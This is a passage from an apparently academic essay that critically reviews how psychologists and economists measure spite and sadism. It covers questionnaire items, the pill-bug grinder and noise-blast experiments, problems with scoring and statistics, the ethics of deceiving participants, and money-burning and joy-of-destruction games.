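The harm to each person is clear in the punch item. In the payoff model, a person accepts one punch to inflict two only if the weight they put on the other person's welfare is below −1/2. The parking item is harder to interpret. If Ruth dawdles for 20 seconds and the delay matters equally to her and the waiting driver, her weight must be below −1, which is more spiteful than the punch item requires. But if she is in no hurry, she loses nothing by waiting, and even slight ill will is enough. In Washington State University's *Spite raised to a new scale*, Marcus gives this behaviour as an example of the tiny acts of spite that probably happen every day.

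In three of the kept items, the respondent explicitly accepts harm or expense: taking the punch, paying to see a disliked classmate fail an exam, and paying more for goods if disliked people have to pay even more. These three items have the highest discriminations in the scale. That is good, because the items closest to the definition of spitefulness are also the most informative.

Four other items describe a feeling instead of a choice. One is about being glad when an official fails, even if the failure hurts the respondent's own community. A person could feel this without being willing to cause the failure, so the item may measure schadenfreude more than spite.

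A more serious problem is that nearly every item gives the respondent a reason for ill will.

| Reason in the item | Number of items | Example | What else agreement could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is someone the respondent dislikes | 6 | Taking on extra work so that a disliked co-worker must too | Hatred of one person |
| The respondent opposed the official's election | 2 | Being glad when the official fails | Partisanship |
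| Someone complains, hurries the respondent or wants their space | 5 | Turning the music up after a neighbour complains | Retaliation, or dislike of being told what to do |
| The target deserves punishment | 2 | Suffering a little to see it happen | Revenge or a sense of justice |
| Others get more | 2 | Preferring that nobody gets extra credit | Envy or a sense of fairness |

No item describes accepting harm to oneself in order to harm a stranger who has done nothing wrong and has no advantage. If Ruth thinks of Martin whenever she reads "someone I did not like", she could get a high score because of him alone. One item in the original pool was about having deliberately hurt someone while knowing that it would also hurt oneself, with no reason given. This is nearly the definition of spite, but the item's discrimination was only .81 and the researchers dropped it. A psychologist could ask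 Ruth the punch question three times, about a person she dislikes, a stranger and a friend, and compare her answers.

### Revenge, justice and envy

Some evidence suggests that the scale picks up these other motives. Covarrubias-Paniagua found that it correlated at .54 with vengefulness and at .59 with negative reciprocity beliefs (that people should repay bad treatment with bad treatment). These correlations are strong, about as high as the one between spitefulness and aggression, but some spite may still have nothing to do with revenge.

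The thesis also makes the opposite criticism, that the scale requires the spiteful person to lose something. It proposes that spite is planned retaliation, with or without such a loss, and tests a new measure that asks people how they would respond to someone who had wronged them. The new measure had poor reliability, with an alpha of .60 for what people thought they would really do and .35 for what they would ideally do. I think even a reliable version would make the problem worse, because a measure based on retaliation cannot separate spite from revenge.

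Some spite may also have social benefits. Martínez and Maner, in *Individual differences in spite predict costly third‐party punishment*, report that more spiteful people were more willing to pay to punish selfish behaviour as a third party. Most of us would not worry much about an angry bystander who gives up money to punish a cheat, but that person might well agree with both of the scale's items about deserved punishment.

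But people differ in how readily they decide that punishment is deserved. Zeigler-Hill, Vonk and colleagues (2025), in *Spitefulness and envy*, looked at spitefulness and two kinds of envy. Malicious envy is a wish to bring down the person who is better off, while benign envy is a wish to catch up. Among 901 students, spitefulness went with malicious envy, even after controlling for basic personality traits, but not with benign envy. In two further samples, of 356 students and 748 other adults, two attitudes to justice statistically accounted for at least part of the link with malicious envy. Spiteful people tended to see themselves as victims of injustice, and they cared less about whether they treated others fairly. (Seeing oneself as a victim also linked spitefulness indirectly to benign envy, which the researchers had not expected.)

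This kind of statistical mediation cannot show which came first. Feeling wronged might make people spiteful, or spiteful people might feel wronged because it justifies their spite. Either way, the result makes the items about deserved punishment look more useful, because people who often feel cheated may readily agree with them, and might sincerely describe their spite as justice in an interview.

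### Translations and a version for politicians

Researchers have translated the scale into several languages, including Spanish, Turkish and Brazilian Portuguese. *An investigation of spitefulness in violent offenders* tested an Italian version on 249 violent offenders and 172 other men. A single factor fitted the answers, but metric and scalar invariance were only partial, so the two groups' totals are not strictly comparable.

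Blunt items about punches and feuds with neighbours might also put off respondents with a public reputation. *A Short Scale to Measure Self-Reported Aversive Personality in Political Elites* introduces a six-item questionnaire that draws on Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and spitefulness and was developed in two studies of German politicians. Maier, Oschatz and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Retest Reliability of the Political Elites Aversive Personality Scale (PEAPS)*, explain that its items avoid very extreme wording so that politicians can use them to describe themselves. However, with six items for four traits, the questionnaire has too few on spitefulness to distinguish a spiteful politician from one who is merely vain or manipulative.

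## Testing for sadism by what people do: insects and noise blasts

A sadism questionnaire can record only what people know about themselves and are willing to admit. To get around this, some psychologists give people a chance to be cruel and watch what they do. Real harm would be unethical, so the experiments use insects that survive without the participants' knowledge and human victims who don't exist.

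Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) described two such experiments in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, and other researchers have since adapted them. Buckels's 2012 thesis consists of the same two experiments, so the thesis and the article count as one piece of evidence.

### Choosing to kill an insect

The first experiment had usable data from 71 psychology students, nearly three-quarters of them women. They filled in the SSIS and questionnaires on the other dark traits and on disgust. The experimenter told them that the study was about personality and tolerance for challenging jobs, then offered them four jobs. They could kill bugs, help the experimenter kill bugs, clean dirty toilets or endure the pain of ice water.

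Students who chose to kill got a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs in cups labeled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. They were told to drop the bugs in, force down the cover and grind them, starting with Muffin. The machine made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades. Helpers only handed the cups to the experimenter. Students who chose the toilets or the ice water learned they didn't have to go through with it. Everyone then rated their emotions.

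Nineteen students (26.8 percent) chose to kill insects and another 19 chose to help. Twenty-four chose the toilets and nine chose the ice water. These totals don't show how common sadism is, because the researchers deliberately left out any pleasant or neutral option, which they expected most people to choose. If the 71 students had picked a job at random, about a quarter would have chosen to kill.

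Students who chose to kill bugs had higher sadism scores on average. The researchers ranked the jobs by cruelty, with killing at the top, helping with the killing next, and cleaning toilets and enduring ice water together at the bottom. They then used a regression to predict each student's choice from sadism, holding constant the other dark traits, sex and fear of bugs. Each extra point on the sadism scale multiplied the odds of a crueller choice by 3.41. A whole point is a large difference on this scale, and an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds by 2.10.

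Suppose a student of average sadism has a 27 percent chance of choosing to kill, or odds of 0.37 to 1. A student one standard deviation above average then has odds of 0.37 × 2.10 = 0.78 to 1, or a chance of about 44 percent. A student one standard deviation below average has a chance of about 15 percent. So if Ruth chose to kill the bugs, we should change our opinion of her only a little.

The estimate is also very uncertain. The 95 percent interval around 3.41 runs from 1.09 to 10.76, which would put the more sadistic student's chance anywhere from 28 to 61 percent. In a footnote, the researchers report that the odds ratio fell to 2.39 when they did not control for sex and fear of bugs, with an interval from 0.82 to 6.90, which includes 1, the value for no effect. Controlling for fear of bugs makes sense, since a sadist who is afraid of bugs might choose the toilets instead. But the result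 was statistically significant only with these controls, and the researchers mention no analysis plan fixed in advance.

The results on enjoyment look stronger but are harder to interpret. Among highly sadistic students, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who did not (*p* = .006), while students low in sadism showed no such difference. However, the researchers measured emotions only after the task, and the students had chosen their own tasks, so those who killed bugs may have been in a better mood from the start. Part of the gap came from unusually low pleasure among sadistic students who had not killed bugs, and the researchers suggest that these students regretted their choice. The pleasure score averaged ratings of "happy", "excited" and "aroused", and nervousness could raise the last two.

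The researchers also conclude that people with low sadism scores would rather endure ice water than hurt a living thing, but only nine students chose the ice water, and none of them had to endure it.

### Working to hurt a stranger

In the second experiment, another 71 students played a computer game against a student of the same sex who was supposedly in another room. In each round, both players chose a level of white noise from 0 to 10, where 10 was 90 decibels. Whoever pressed a button faster could blast the other for up to five seconds. The opponent was fictitious. The program gave every participant six wins in eight rounds and always set the opponent's noise to 0, so participants were never provoked.

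The researchers randomly assigned 32 students to a group that could deliver a blast as soon as they won. The other 39 first had to count how often a certain letter appeared in two or three paragraphs of nonsense text. They could skip both the counting and the blast, and the researchers recorded how many times they did the counting. The table gives the correlations with each measure, controlling for sex.

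| Trait | Strength of easy blasts | Later easy blasts, given the first | Times worked to blast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadism | .57 | .42 | .40 |
| Psychopathy | .62 | .22 | .22 |
| Narcissism | .39 | .07 | −.04 |
| Machiavellianism | .12 | −.05 | .04 |
| Empathic concern | −.38 | −.09 | −.35 |

When blasting was easy, psychopathy predicted it at least as well as sadism did. The middle column compares the noise levels students chose after learning that the opponent was harmless with the levels expected from their first choice. The researchers say that sadists increased the intensity of their attack at this point, but a student could also get a high score by lowering the volume less than other students did.

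The last column is the basis for the article's best-known claim, that only sadists were willing to work for the chance to hurt an innocent person. When the researchers put all four traits and sex into one regression, the effect of sadism had a *p*-value of .08, above the usual .05 threshold. The standardized effect was 0.62, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.1 to 1.3. When they left out sex, the *p*-value rose to .14. The researchers call the effect "marginally significant" in the results section but omit this qualification from the abstract.

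The group also seems to have been smaller than 39. The regression has 21 degrees of freedom, which is the number of people minus the number of quantities the model estimates. It estimates six, so it must have included 27 people. (The same calculation gives the expected 32 for the other group.) The correlations were probably also calculated from about 27 people. The article marks the −.35 for empathic concern as not significant at the .05 level, which fits a group of 27 (*p* of about .08) but not one of 39 (*p* of about .03). The article doesn't explain what happened to the other twelve. Missing answers would be a harmless explanation, but leaving out people who never did the work, for example, would change what the result means.

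The word "only" is also a problem, because the difference between .40 for sadism and .22 for psychopathy could easily be chance in a group of this size. So the data don't show that psychopathic people were unwilling to work. The researchers didn't divide participants into sadists and everyone else either, so "only sadists" is shorthand for a correlation.

The Association for Psychological Science nevertheless repeated the claim without the *p*-value in its press release, as did the British Psychological Society's *A laboratory study of "everyday sadism"*. *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* goes further, stating that sadists "will pay a price" to put a live bug in a grinder, although the students who chose the grinder gave up nothing to do so. A more accurate summary would be that more sadistic students tended to work more often to blast a harmless opponent with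 noise, and that the study was too small to show whether sadism predicts this better than psychopathy does.

### Maggots and a dull film

In the pill-bug experiment every option was unpleasant. Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression*, report an experiment in which people could simply do nothing. Young (2022), in *People behave more sadistically when they're bored*, describes how it worked. The 129 participants handed in their phones and sat in a cubicle with a modified coffee grinder and three maggots in named cups. For 20 minutes they watched either a film of a waterfall, which the researchers meant to be boring, or a documentary about the Alps. They could shred the maggots during the film if they wished. (As with the pill bugs, the grinder did no harm.)

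Thirteen people used the grinder, 12 of them from the bored group that watched the waterfall. If the two groups were about equal in size, roughly 18 percent of the bored participants shredded a maggot, compared with under 2 percent of the others. In the pill bug study, 27 percent of the students chose to kill. Because that rate is higher, many of them may have chosen killing mainly to avoid the toilets and ice water. The two studies used different creatures and participants, so this comparison is only suggestive.

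The maggot experiment also shows that behavior in a test can depend on the situation as much as on the person. In later online studies, Pfattheicher and colleagues let bored people change another participant's pay. When people could either raise or cut the pay, boredom led to more cutting only among those high in sadism. When they could only cut it, boredom had this effect even among people with the lowest sadism scores. Researchers who want to identify sadists should therefore give people something to do other than harm someone.

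But the effect of boredom may depend on whether harming others costs the participant anything. Müller-Boysen, Pirla and Pfattheicher (2025), in *On the relation between boredom and social behavior*, ran an experiment with 3,568 people in which every action had a cost, partly to discourage random responses, and one option always affected nobody else. They found no clear overall effect of boredom on antisocial behavior, and no sign that the effect depended on a person's level of the Dark Factor. The study used a different game and did not use a sadism scale to test who was most affected, so it doesn't directly contradict the older result. But it suggests that when harming others costs nothing, some participants may press the button just to have something to do.

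### Enjoying harm and doing harm

These experiments are meant to detect enjoyment, but they mostly measure harm. Jill Lobbestael and three colleagues in Maastricht measured the two separately by giving 120 people an insect task and a noise task and comparing their pleasure before and after each. Dolan (2025), in *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure*, reports that 11 percent felt more pleasure after grinding bugs and 20 percent after blasting noise at a person, who was really an actor in a recorded video. People who scored higher on coldheartedness, a part of psychopathy, enjoyed the grinding more but did not grind more bugs. Psychopathy did not strongly predict noise blasting, and more narcissistic people did less of it.

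Counting the bugs people crush is a poor substitute for asking them whether they enjoyed it. The percentage who felt better afterwards is also hard to interpret, because some people would feel a little better after any task, perhaps just from relief that it was over. The experiment would need a similar task without a victim to show how many people this applies to.

Siamro and Jordan found a similar gap in answers to short stories about someone causing emotional harm. CAST scores correlated at .37 with willingness to do something similar but at only .13 with positive feelings about the story. Their own affective sadism scale predicted positive feelings even after they controlled for CAST scores, and the CAST added nothing to that scale's prediction.

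Results also depend on when people are asked how they feel. Buckels and colleagues asked about pleasure after the task and found more of it in sadists who had chosen to kill insects. This seems to conflict with the eight studies in *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior*, in which sadistic people's mood got worse after aggression. In those studies, pleasure during aggression accounted for much of the association between sadism and aggression, and the association remained after the researchers controlled for impulsivity, general aggressiveness and other dark traits. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Chester compares the pattern to drinking, with a brief high followed by a hangover. He suggests that sadists may look for another victim to feel better, as a heavy drinker treats a hangover with another drink.

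The two findings may be compatible. Sadists who killed could have felt worse than they did before the task and still have felt better than sadists who did not kill. Buckels and colleagues could not check this because they compared killers with non-killers and did not measure mood before the task.

### Reasons other than cruelty

A person may kill a pill bug without wanting it to suffer. Low sensitivity to disgust could explain the choice, since someone with a strong stomach might pick any of the messy jobs. Buckels and colleagues have good evidence against this explanation. Sadism was unrelated to disgust sensitivity (*r* = .02), and controlling for disgust left the odds ratio almost unchanged at 3.37. People who could tolerate filth could also have chosen to clean a dirty toilet instead of killing bugs.

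Indifference is a more serious alternative explanation. A student who cares nothing about insects may see grinding three of them as the quickest and least unpleasant of the four jobs. Such a student would be callous but need not enjoy the killing. The researchers controlled for psychopathy, which includes callousness, but their scale had an alpha of only .68. Controlling for an imprecise measure of a trait removes only part of the trait's influence, and the rest can show up as an effect of sadism.

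Obedience could also play a part. The experimenter presents killing as a legitimate job and stays in the room while the student does it. In a grinder experiment described by Lobbestael and colleagues, participants had to start by killing either one bug or five, and those who started with five showed more favorable changes in feeling. Macmillan's *Does Killing Beget Killing?* adds that people who first killed five bugs in such an experiment killed more later, perhaps to justify what they had already done. Instructions can therefore increase both the killing and the good feelings. The maggot experiment avoids some of this pressure because participants were allowed to use the grinder but not told to.

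The noise task has a similar problem, since a dutiful student may think the experimenter expects some noise. But dutifulness doesn't explain the letter-counting result very well. More sadistic students were less conscientious (*r* = −.28), so if diligence were all that mattered, they should have done less of the dull work.

Some participants may also not believe that the opponent is real. Buckels and colleagues played sound that supposedly came from the opponent's room, but their article doesn't report how many students realized the opponent was fake. A harmless person who realizes this could look cruel by turning the noise up to 10 out of curiosity, while a sadist could look harmless because they have no reason to turn it up. Psychology students seem especially likely to be suspicious, because their courses cover famous experiments with fake victims.

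Even if every participant believes the story, willingness to harm insects may not predict much about willingness to harm people. Buckels and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the "same sadistic personalities" went out of their way to hurt people in the second experiment. They can only mean the same kind of personality, because the second experiment had different participants and a different sadism scale. If sadists' pleasure also depends on believing that the victim suffers, they have little to enjoy in grinding up a pill bug, and the bugs' names and the crunching sound only partly make up for this. If Ruth enjoys Martin's distress because he is a rival who knows what is happening to him, she may find the grinder merely unpleasant.

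### Thirteen ways to score a noise blast

A noise blast has a level and a duration, and each participant delivers several, so a researcher must decide how to combine these levels and durations into one number. Suppose Ruth and Martin each win six rounds against a stranger. Ruth chooses level 1 for one second four times, then level 10 for five seconds twice. Martin chooses level 5 for two seconds every time.

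| Way of scoring | Ruth | Martin | More aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level | 4 | 5 | Martin |
| Level in the first round | 1 | 5 | Martin |
| Average duration in seconds | 2.3 | 2 | Ruth |
| Average of level × duration | 17.3 | 10 | Ruth |
| Number of blasts at level 8 or above | 2 | 0 | Ruth |
| Average later level minus first level | 3.6 | 0 | Ruth |

Each of these could be a sensible measure of something, but a researcher might try several and report only the one that gives a significant result. Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014), in *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, found at least 13 ways of scoring the noise game, which researchers call the competitive reaction time task (CRTT). They applied the published methods to data from three studies and found large differences in the size and statistical significance of the effects. If 13 scores were independent and there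 was no real effect, the chance that at least one would reach *p* < .05 would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49 percent. The real scores overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5 percent.

*The competitive reaction time task* (2019) defends the method, arguing that laboratory measures let researchers draw conclusions about causes and that a flexible task can test a wide range of hypotheses. The second point is a fair reply to the complaint that laboratories use different versions. For example, a study of anger may need an opponent who provokes people, while a study of sadism needs one who doesn't. But flexibility doesn't justify choosing a score after seeing the results, and researchers can adapt the task to their question while still naming the score beforehand.

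Sadism predicted all three measures in the 2013 article, which counts somewhat in favor of the results on this point. But it is still hard to tell whether having to work changed anything, because students who did not have to work were scored by the strength of their blasts, while those who did were scored by how often they worked. A direct test would count blasts in both groups.

### Deceiving the participants

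These experiments deceive people about whether they are hurting anyone, so participants can't give fully informed consent. The usual defense is that no person or insect is harmed, and that an experiment without deception would either need a real victim or miss the behavior altogether. A student who pushes Muffin into the grinder may be relieved to hear afterwards that Muffin is alive, but he also learns that he was willing to kill it for course credit. Researchers can reduce the harm by warning people that they will withhold some information, explaining everything at the end and letting people withdraw their data. But they can't undo what the student learned about himself or stop him from telling later participants about the deception.

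Some methods need no fake victim. In the voodoo doll task, a participant sticks pins into a doll that represents someone, and the researcher counts the pins. *The voodoo doll task* presents this as a valid measure of "aggressive inclinations", on the theory that people transfer a person's characteristics to the doll. Its drawback for measuring sadism is that participants know the doll doesn't suffer, so the pin count may measure anger at the person better than enjoyment of their pain. Short stories like those of Siamro and Jordan also avoid deception, but they again depend on what people will admit.

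### A better test of enjoyment

A test that isolates enjoyment should use a victim who has done nothing to provoke the participant. In an experiment described in Neuroscience News' *Revenge is Sweet*, some participants got only three of 30 passes in a ball game and could then blast one of the players who had left them out with noise of up to 105 decibels. Most people might enjoy that a little. Quansah and Gagnon (2023), in *Toward an Integrative Approach to the Study of Positive-Affect-Related Aggression*, point out that even very nonviolent people can feel good about aggression under some conditions, including revenge for a betrayal or a rejection. Pleasure in hurting someone harmless is better evidence of sadism. Reidy, Zeichner and Seibert (2011), in *Unprovoked Aggression*, used an unprovoked task before the 2013 experiments and, according to Buckels and colleagues, found that an indirect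 measure of sadism predicted aggression independently of psychopathy.

Participants should also have to give something up to do harm, which discourages idle or careless harm, and they should have an equally unpleasant alternative without a victim. The toilets and ice water were a good attempt, but they differ from bug killing in too many ways. Ruth could instead choose between putting a bug or a dry bean through the same machine, with the same crunch and mess. Someone who is indifferent to insects has no reason to prefer the bug. If Ruth will count letters for ten minutes to get the bug instead of the bean, callousness alone can't explain her choice. Curiosity still might, so the researcher should offer her the choice more than once.

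The researcher should ask about Ruth's feelings before, during and after the act, and ask the same questions of people who only grind beans. Randomly varying the victim's reaction would also help. In a noise task, half the participants could hear the opponent gasp and the other half nothing. The gasp should increase a sadist's pleasure but not the pleasure of someone who just likes pressing buttons.

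Finally, the researcher should choose the score, the control variables and the exclusion rules before collecting data. One way to do this is a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan before the results exist. Müller-Boysen and colleagues used this format. A study also needs about 85 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .30. That is around three times as many as seem to have been in the analysis behind the claim about "only sadists". Separating sadism from psychopathy would take even more people, because the two traits overlap so much.

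## Testing for spite with money games

Economists test for spite with games that need no deception, because the victim is another participant who really goes home with less money. These games measure spite better than sadism, because the experimenter knows how much a player gave up and how much the victim lost as a result, but seldom learns whether the player enjoyed causing the loss.

### Burning other people's money

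Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, gave 116 people, mostly students, the chance to pay to destroy each other's money. The players sat behind screens in groups of four and first spent ten rounds betting with tokens. The two players in each group whose surnames came first in the alphabet got 130 tokens a round, while the other two got 100. The favored pair then received a gift of 500 more tokens, which everyone knew about. By then the favored players had about £11 each on average and the others about £6. Each player could then destroy the others' money, once and anonymously. Destroying a pound cost 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence, depending on the session.

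Nearly two-thirds of the players (62.5 percent) burned some money, and the average player lost almost half of her earnings this way. The price made no detectable difference to how many people burned money, although the researchers had expected a price of 25 pence to put nearly everyone off. People facing the highest price destroyed less (about 525 tokens on average, compared with 940 at the lower prices) but still spent about 15 percent of their own money on it.

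Burners mostly targeted the richest player. The unlucky players focused on money that had come from the gift, and destroyed roughly one extra token for each token of unearned advantage. The favored players burned others' money because they feared being attacked. One of them, who had received the gift and also won the most at betting, wrote afterwards that he knew the others would "fry" him, so he burned their money first. The game therefore measures a mix of spite, resentment of unfairness and fear of attack.

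### The joy-of-destruction game

To remove the unfairness, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, designed a game in which both players could expect to earn the same. Forty students at Tilburg University rated magazine advertisements for pay and kept the same anonymous partner throughout. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of the partner's earnings, at no cost or gain to themselves.

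In the open version, the partner saw how much the student had destroyed. In the hidden version, a random draw also destroyed up to €1.60, so the partner usually couldn't tell whether the student or the draw was responsible. Students destroyed money in 8.5 percent of decisions in the open version and 39.4 percent in the hidden one. In both versions, destruction rose sharply in the last round, when the partner could no longer retaliate. Abbink and Sadrieh conclude that fear of retaliation rather than kindness kept the open rate low.

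Klaus Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann then charged players to destroy each other's money, in a one-round version described in *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009). Each unit a player spent destroyed five of the other player's. According to Jeon and Mago's review of these experiments, *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (2026), 10 percent of players paid to destroy when their choice was visible, and 25.8 percent did so when chance might destroy the money anyway.

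That increase is odd if players care only about how much the other person ends up with. When chance might take the money anyway, paying to destroy it does less harm on average, so a spiteful player should be less willing to pay. Retaliation can't explain the difference either, because the game had only one round. More likely, some people want to do harm but are held back by shame or guilt, and the random draw gives them an excuse. To find these people, a tester should let them act in secret.

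### Price, secrecy and provocation

*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) pooled 95 studies with 24,086 participants. On average, people reduced someone else's earnings in about 30 percent of the opportunities they had, with rates of 23 percent in money-burning games and 34 percent in joy-of-destruction games. They destroyed about 20 percent of the maximum possible.

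In these two kinds of game, people destroyed other players' money less often when doing so cost them something. The researchers recorded only whether there was a cost, not how high it was, so their result doesn't show how quickly spite declines as the cost rises.

The evidence on secrecy is less clear than the Tilburg experiment suggests. Across all the games, people destroyed money about 15 percentage points less often when other participants could see them, but this estimate was only marginally significant. Being seen by the victim made no clear difference. Jeon and Mago describe experiments by Bauer and colleagues with over 10,000 people, in which the destruction rate rose from about 4 percent to 13 percent when people decided as part of a group and no one could trace the choice to an individual.

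Provocation makes people much more likely to harm others. In "vendetta" games, where two players take turns and can pay to raid each other's winnings, players did so in 60 percent of decisions. But some people also harm those who have treated them well. Marcus and colleagues describe a three-person game in which players who had refused to cooperate quite often paid to reduce the winnings of those who had cooperated.

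### What a choice implies

The table applies the payoff model's rule, that paying *c* to inflict a loss *h* implies a weight below −*c*/*h*, to the main games.

| Choice | Cost | Loss to the other | Weight on the other's payoff | Could dislike of inequality explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn £1 at a price of 2p | £0.02 | £1 | Below −0.02 | Yes, if the other is richer |
| Burn £1 at a price of 25p | £0.25 | £1 | Below −0.25 | Yes, if the other is richer |
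| Pay to destroy an equal's money | 1 | 5 | Below −0.20 | No, unless the player expects an attack |
| Reject $2 of $20 and take $1 instead | $1 | $18 | Below −0.06 | Yes |
| Prefer $4 and $1 to $5 each | $1 | $4 | Below −0.25 | No |
| Destroy money for free | 0 | Any | Zero or below | Sometimes |

The fourth row comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After a rejection, usually neither gets anything. In a version by Pillutla and Murnighan that Marcus and colleagues describe, players who rejected an offer still received a small sum. When players would get $1 for rejecting and thought the proposer knew this, more than a third turned down $2 out of $20, giving up $1 to stop the proposer from getting $18.

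Marcus and colleagues call this spiteful, but a dislike of unfairness explains it just as well. Suppose Ruth cares about Martin's money only in comparison with her own, and loses *m* dollars' worth of satisfaction for every dollar she is behind him and *n* for every dollar she is ahead. If she accepts, she has $2 and is $16 behind, which is worth 2 − 16*m*. If she rejects, she has $1 and is $1 ahead, which is worth 1 − *n*. She will reject whenever 16*m* is greater than 1 + *n*. If being ahead doesn't bother her at all, she will reject as long as each dollar she is behind bothers her as much as losing a little more than six cents.

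Suppose Ruth must now choose between $5 each and a split that gives her $4 and Martin $1. The equal split is worth 5 to her, and the unequal one is worth 4 − 3*n*. She will never choose the unequal split unless she enjoys being ahead. Someone who chooses it may want Martin to lose money or may just want to beat him. To tell these motives apart, the experimenter could offer a choice between $8 for Ruth with $4 for Martin and $7 for Ruth with nothing for Martin. Ruth gets more than Martin either way, so if she only wants to beat him, she should take the $8.

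An experimenter can estimate the weight more precisely by asking Ruth to choose at several prices and then carrying out one of her choices, picked at random. If she will pay 10 cents to destroy one of Martin's dollars but not 25 cents, her weight for him is between −0.25 and −0.10.

The money-burning results raise a problem for this method. If people's weights varied smoothly, fewer people should have burned money at 25 pence than at 2 pence, but Zizzo and Oswald found no clear decline. Perhaps most players first decided whether the others deserved their money, and considered the price only when choosing how much to destroy. Or the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate decline, with only about 30 players at each price. If people do choose in the first way, a weight calculated from one game only summarizes what they did in that game, and may not predict well what they would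 pay in another.

### Raising a rival's price

In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) removed the cost of harming others to see how much harm people choose when it is free. In 16 auctions, 48 students at Maastricht University made opening bids for an item. The experimenters announced the highest opening bid, and everyone then made a final bid no lower than their first. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid. Everyone else could buy an identical item afterwards at a fixed price.

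Suppose the leader has bid 100, a second student 60 and Ruth 40. If no one raises their bid, the leader pays 60. If Ruth bids 99, she still loses, but the leader pays 99. Kimbrough and Reiss divided each increase like this by the largest increase that carried no risk of winning, so Ruth would score 1 for bidding 99 and 0 for staying at 40.

Nearly 70 percent of the scores were at or near one of these extremes. Retaliation can't explain the high scores, because students never learned whether anyone had raised the price out of spite. Students might have been bidding what they thought the item was worth, but Kimbrough and Reiss found that neither the students' assigned values nor the later fixed price seemed to account for the bids. Karakostas and colleagues still left auctions of this kind out of their analysis, because they could find no clear rule for separating spite from ordinary overbidding.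 They note that some bidders wrongly believe that a higher bid improves their chances at little cost. That explanation is less convincing here, because the students knew the bid they had to beat.

The payoff model offers a simpler explanation for the two peaks than the existence of two kinds of people, spiteful and harmless. When harm is free, a person with even a slightly negative weight should do as much as possible, and a person with even a slightly positive weight should do none. A population whose weights were spread smoothly around zero would therefore produce two peaks. Charging students for each increase would show which of them had strongly negative weights.

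### Ruling out other motives

A player may destroy money out of fear, boredom or confusion rather than spite. The table lists a control condition for each of the main alternatives.

| Other explanation | Control condition | Spiteful player | Player with the other motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of inequality | The victim is no richer, so harm creates a gap | Still pays | Stops |
| Expected attack | Only one player can destroy | Still pays | Stops |
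| Boredom | An equally costly action harms nobody | Still chooses harm | Chooses either |
| Curiosity | Practice rounds, then repeated real choices | Keeps paying | Loses interest |
| Confusion | In some rounds, paying destroys nothing | Pays only to do harm | Pays in both |
| Small stakes | All sums are much larger, in the same ratio | Still pays, up to a limit | Stops |

The explanation with the strongest evidence is that players expect to be attacked. In Abbink and Herrmann's hidden version, 56.3 percent of those who destroyed money expected the other player to do the same. Those who destroyed money without expecting this made up only about 11 percent of all players. Simunovic and colleagues, whose results Jeon and Mago also report, ran a one-round game in which about half the players struck first when either could attack, but only 4 percent did so when the other player could not. When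 players could defend themselves instead, most of those who had struck first chose defense. In a longer game by Abbink and de Haan, the rate of striking first was 77.8 percent when both players could attack and zero when only one could.

Players do destroy some of each other's money in other one-sided games. Kessler and colleagues found a rate of 15.5 percent, and Chowdhury and colleagues found about 11 percent among Americans playing online. Destruction was free in the online game, while an attacker in the Abbink and de Haan game had to pay and wiped out everything the other player had earned. People may be more willing to do a little damage for free than to pay to destroy all of someone's earnings.

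Zizzo ruled out expected attack as a motive in another way. In a money-burning experiment reported in *Fear the evil eye*, all the players made decisions, but the experimenter carried out only one player's, picked at random. Since a player's decision took effect only if nobody else's did, players had no reason to burn money out of fear of the others. Almost half still did, far more than in the one-sided games. Unequal wealth is a likely reason for the difference.

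Inequality explains less in the joy-of-destruction game. In the Tilburg experiment, students who had rated only one advertisement in a round could expect to be poorer than their partners, so they should have destroyed the most if they disliked inequality. In the hidden version they destroyed 14 cents on average, while students who had rated two advertisements, and could expect to have as much as their partners, destroyed 22 cents. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was the opposite of what a dislike of inequality would produce.

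Boredom and curiosity are harder to exclude, because in the simplest games players can only destroy. Karakostas and colleagues acknowledge that some players may just want something to do, although they mention one experiment that tried to control for this and still found destruction. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* points out that earlier experiments seldom made spite costly or let participants choose to be generous. In the Maastricht auctions, spiteful bidding became more extreme over the 16 rounds. Growing boredom could explain this, but curiosity should have worn off by then.

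Jeon and Mago's model separates the satisfaction of destroying something from satisfaction that depends on how much the victim loses. They take the hidden Tilburg results as strong evidence for the first kind. But a bored or curious player would also enjoy the act itself, so this reading doesn't establish malice. A better test would keep the cost the same and vary the damage. A spiteful player should be more willing to pay to destroy $10 than $1, but the amount shouldn't matter to a bored player.

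Confusion accounts for some burning, but probably not much. When Zizzo and Oswald left out the ten participants who seemed not to have understood the instructions, the share of burners hardly changed. Among those who did seem to understand, 58 percent of those given an extra spoken explanation burned money, compared with 67 percent of the rest. The researchers also reset negative balances to zero, so a player who expected the others to bankrupt her could burn money for free. But burners and non-burners went bankrupt at about the same rate, roughly one in four, which suggests that few people exploited this loophole.

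The small stakes matter more when the games are used to predict behavior outside them. A student who pays 50 pence to annoy a stranger may not risk her job to hurt a colleague. Jeon and Mago report that Masclet and Rebière found people destroyed slightly less when they played for real money than for imaginary money, but reacted to prices and inequality in much the same way. Zizzo and Oswald also point to ultimatum experiments in which similar patterns appeared with larger sums. These results suggest that spite does not disappear as soon as real money is involved, but no experiment can offer stakes as high as a career.

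### How many people are spiteful?

Marcus and colleagues cite two similar estimates, about 20 percent from the economist David Levine in 1998 and roughly 25 percent from Kimbrough and Reiss, but the two measure different things.

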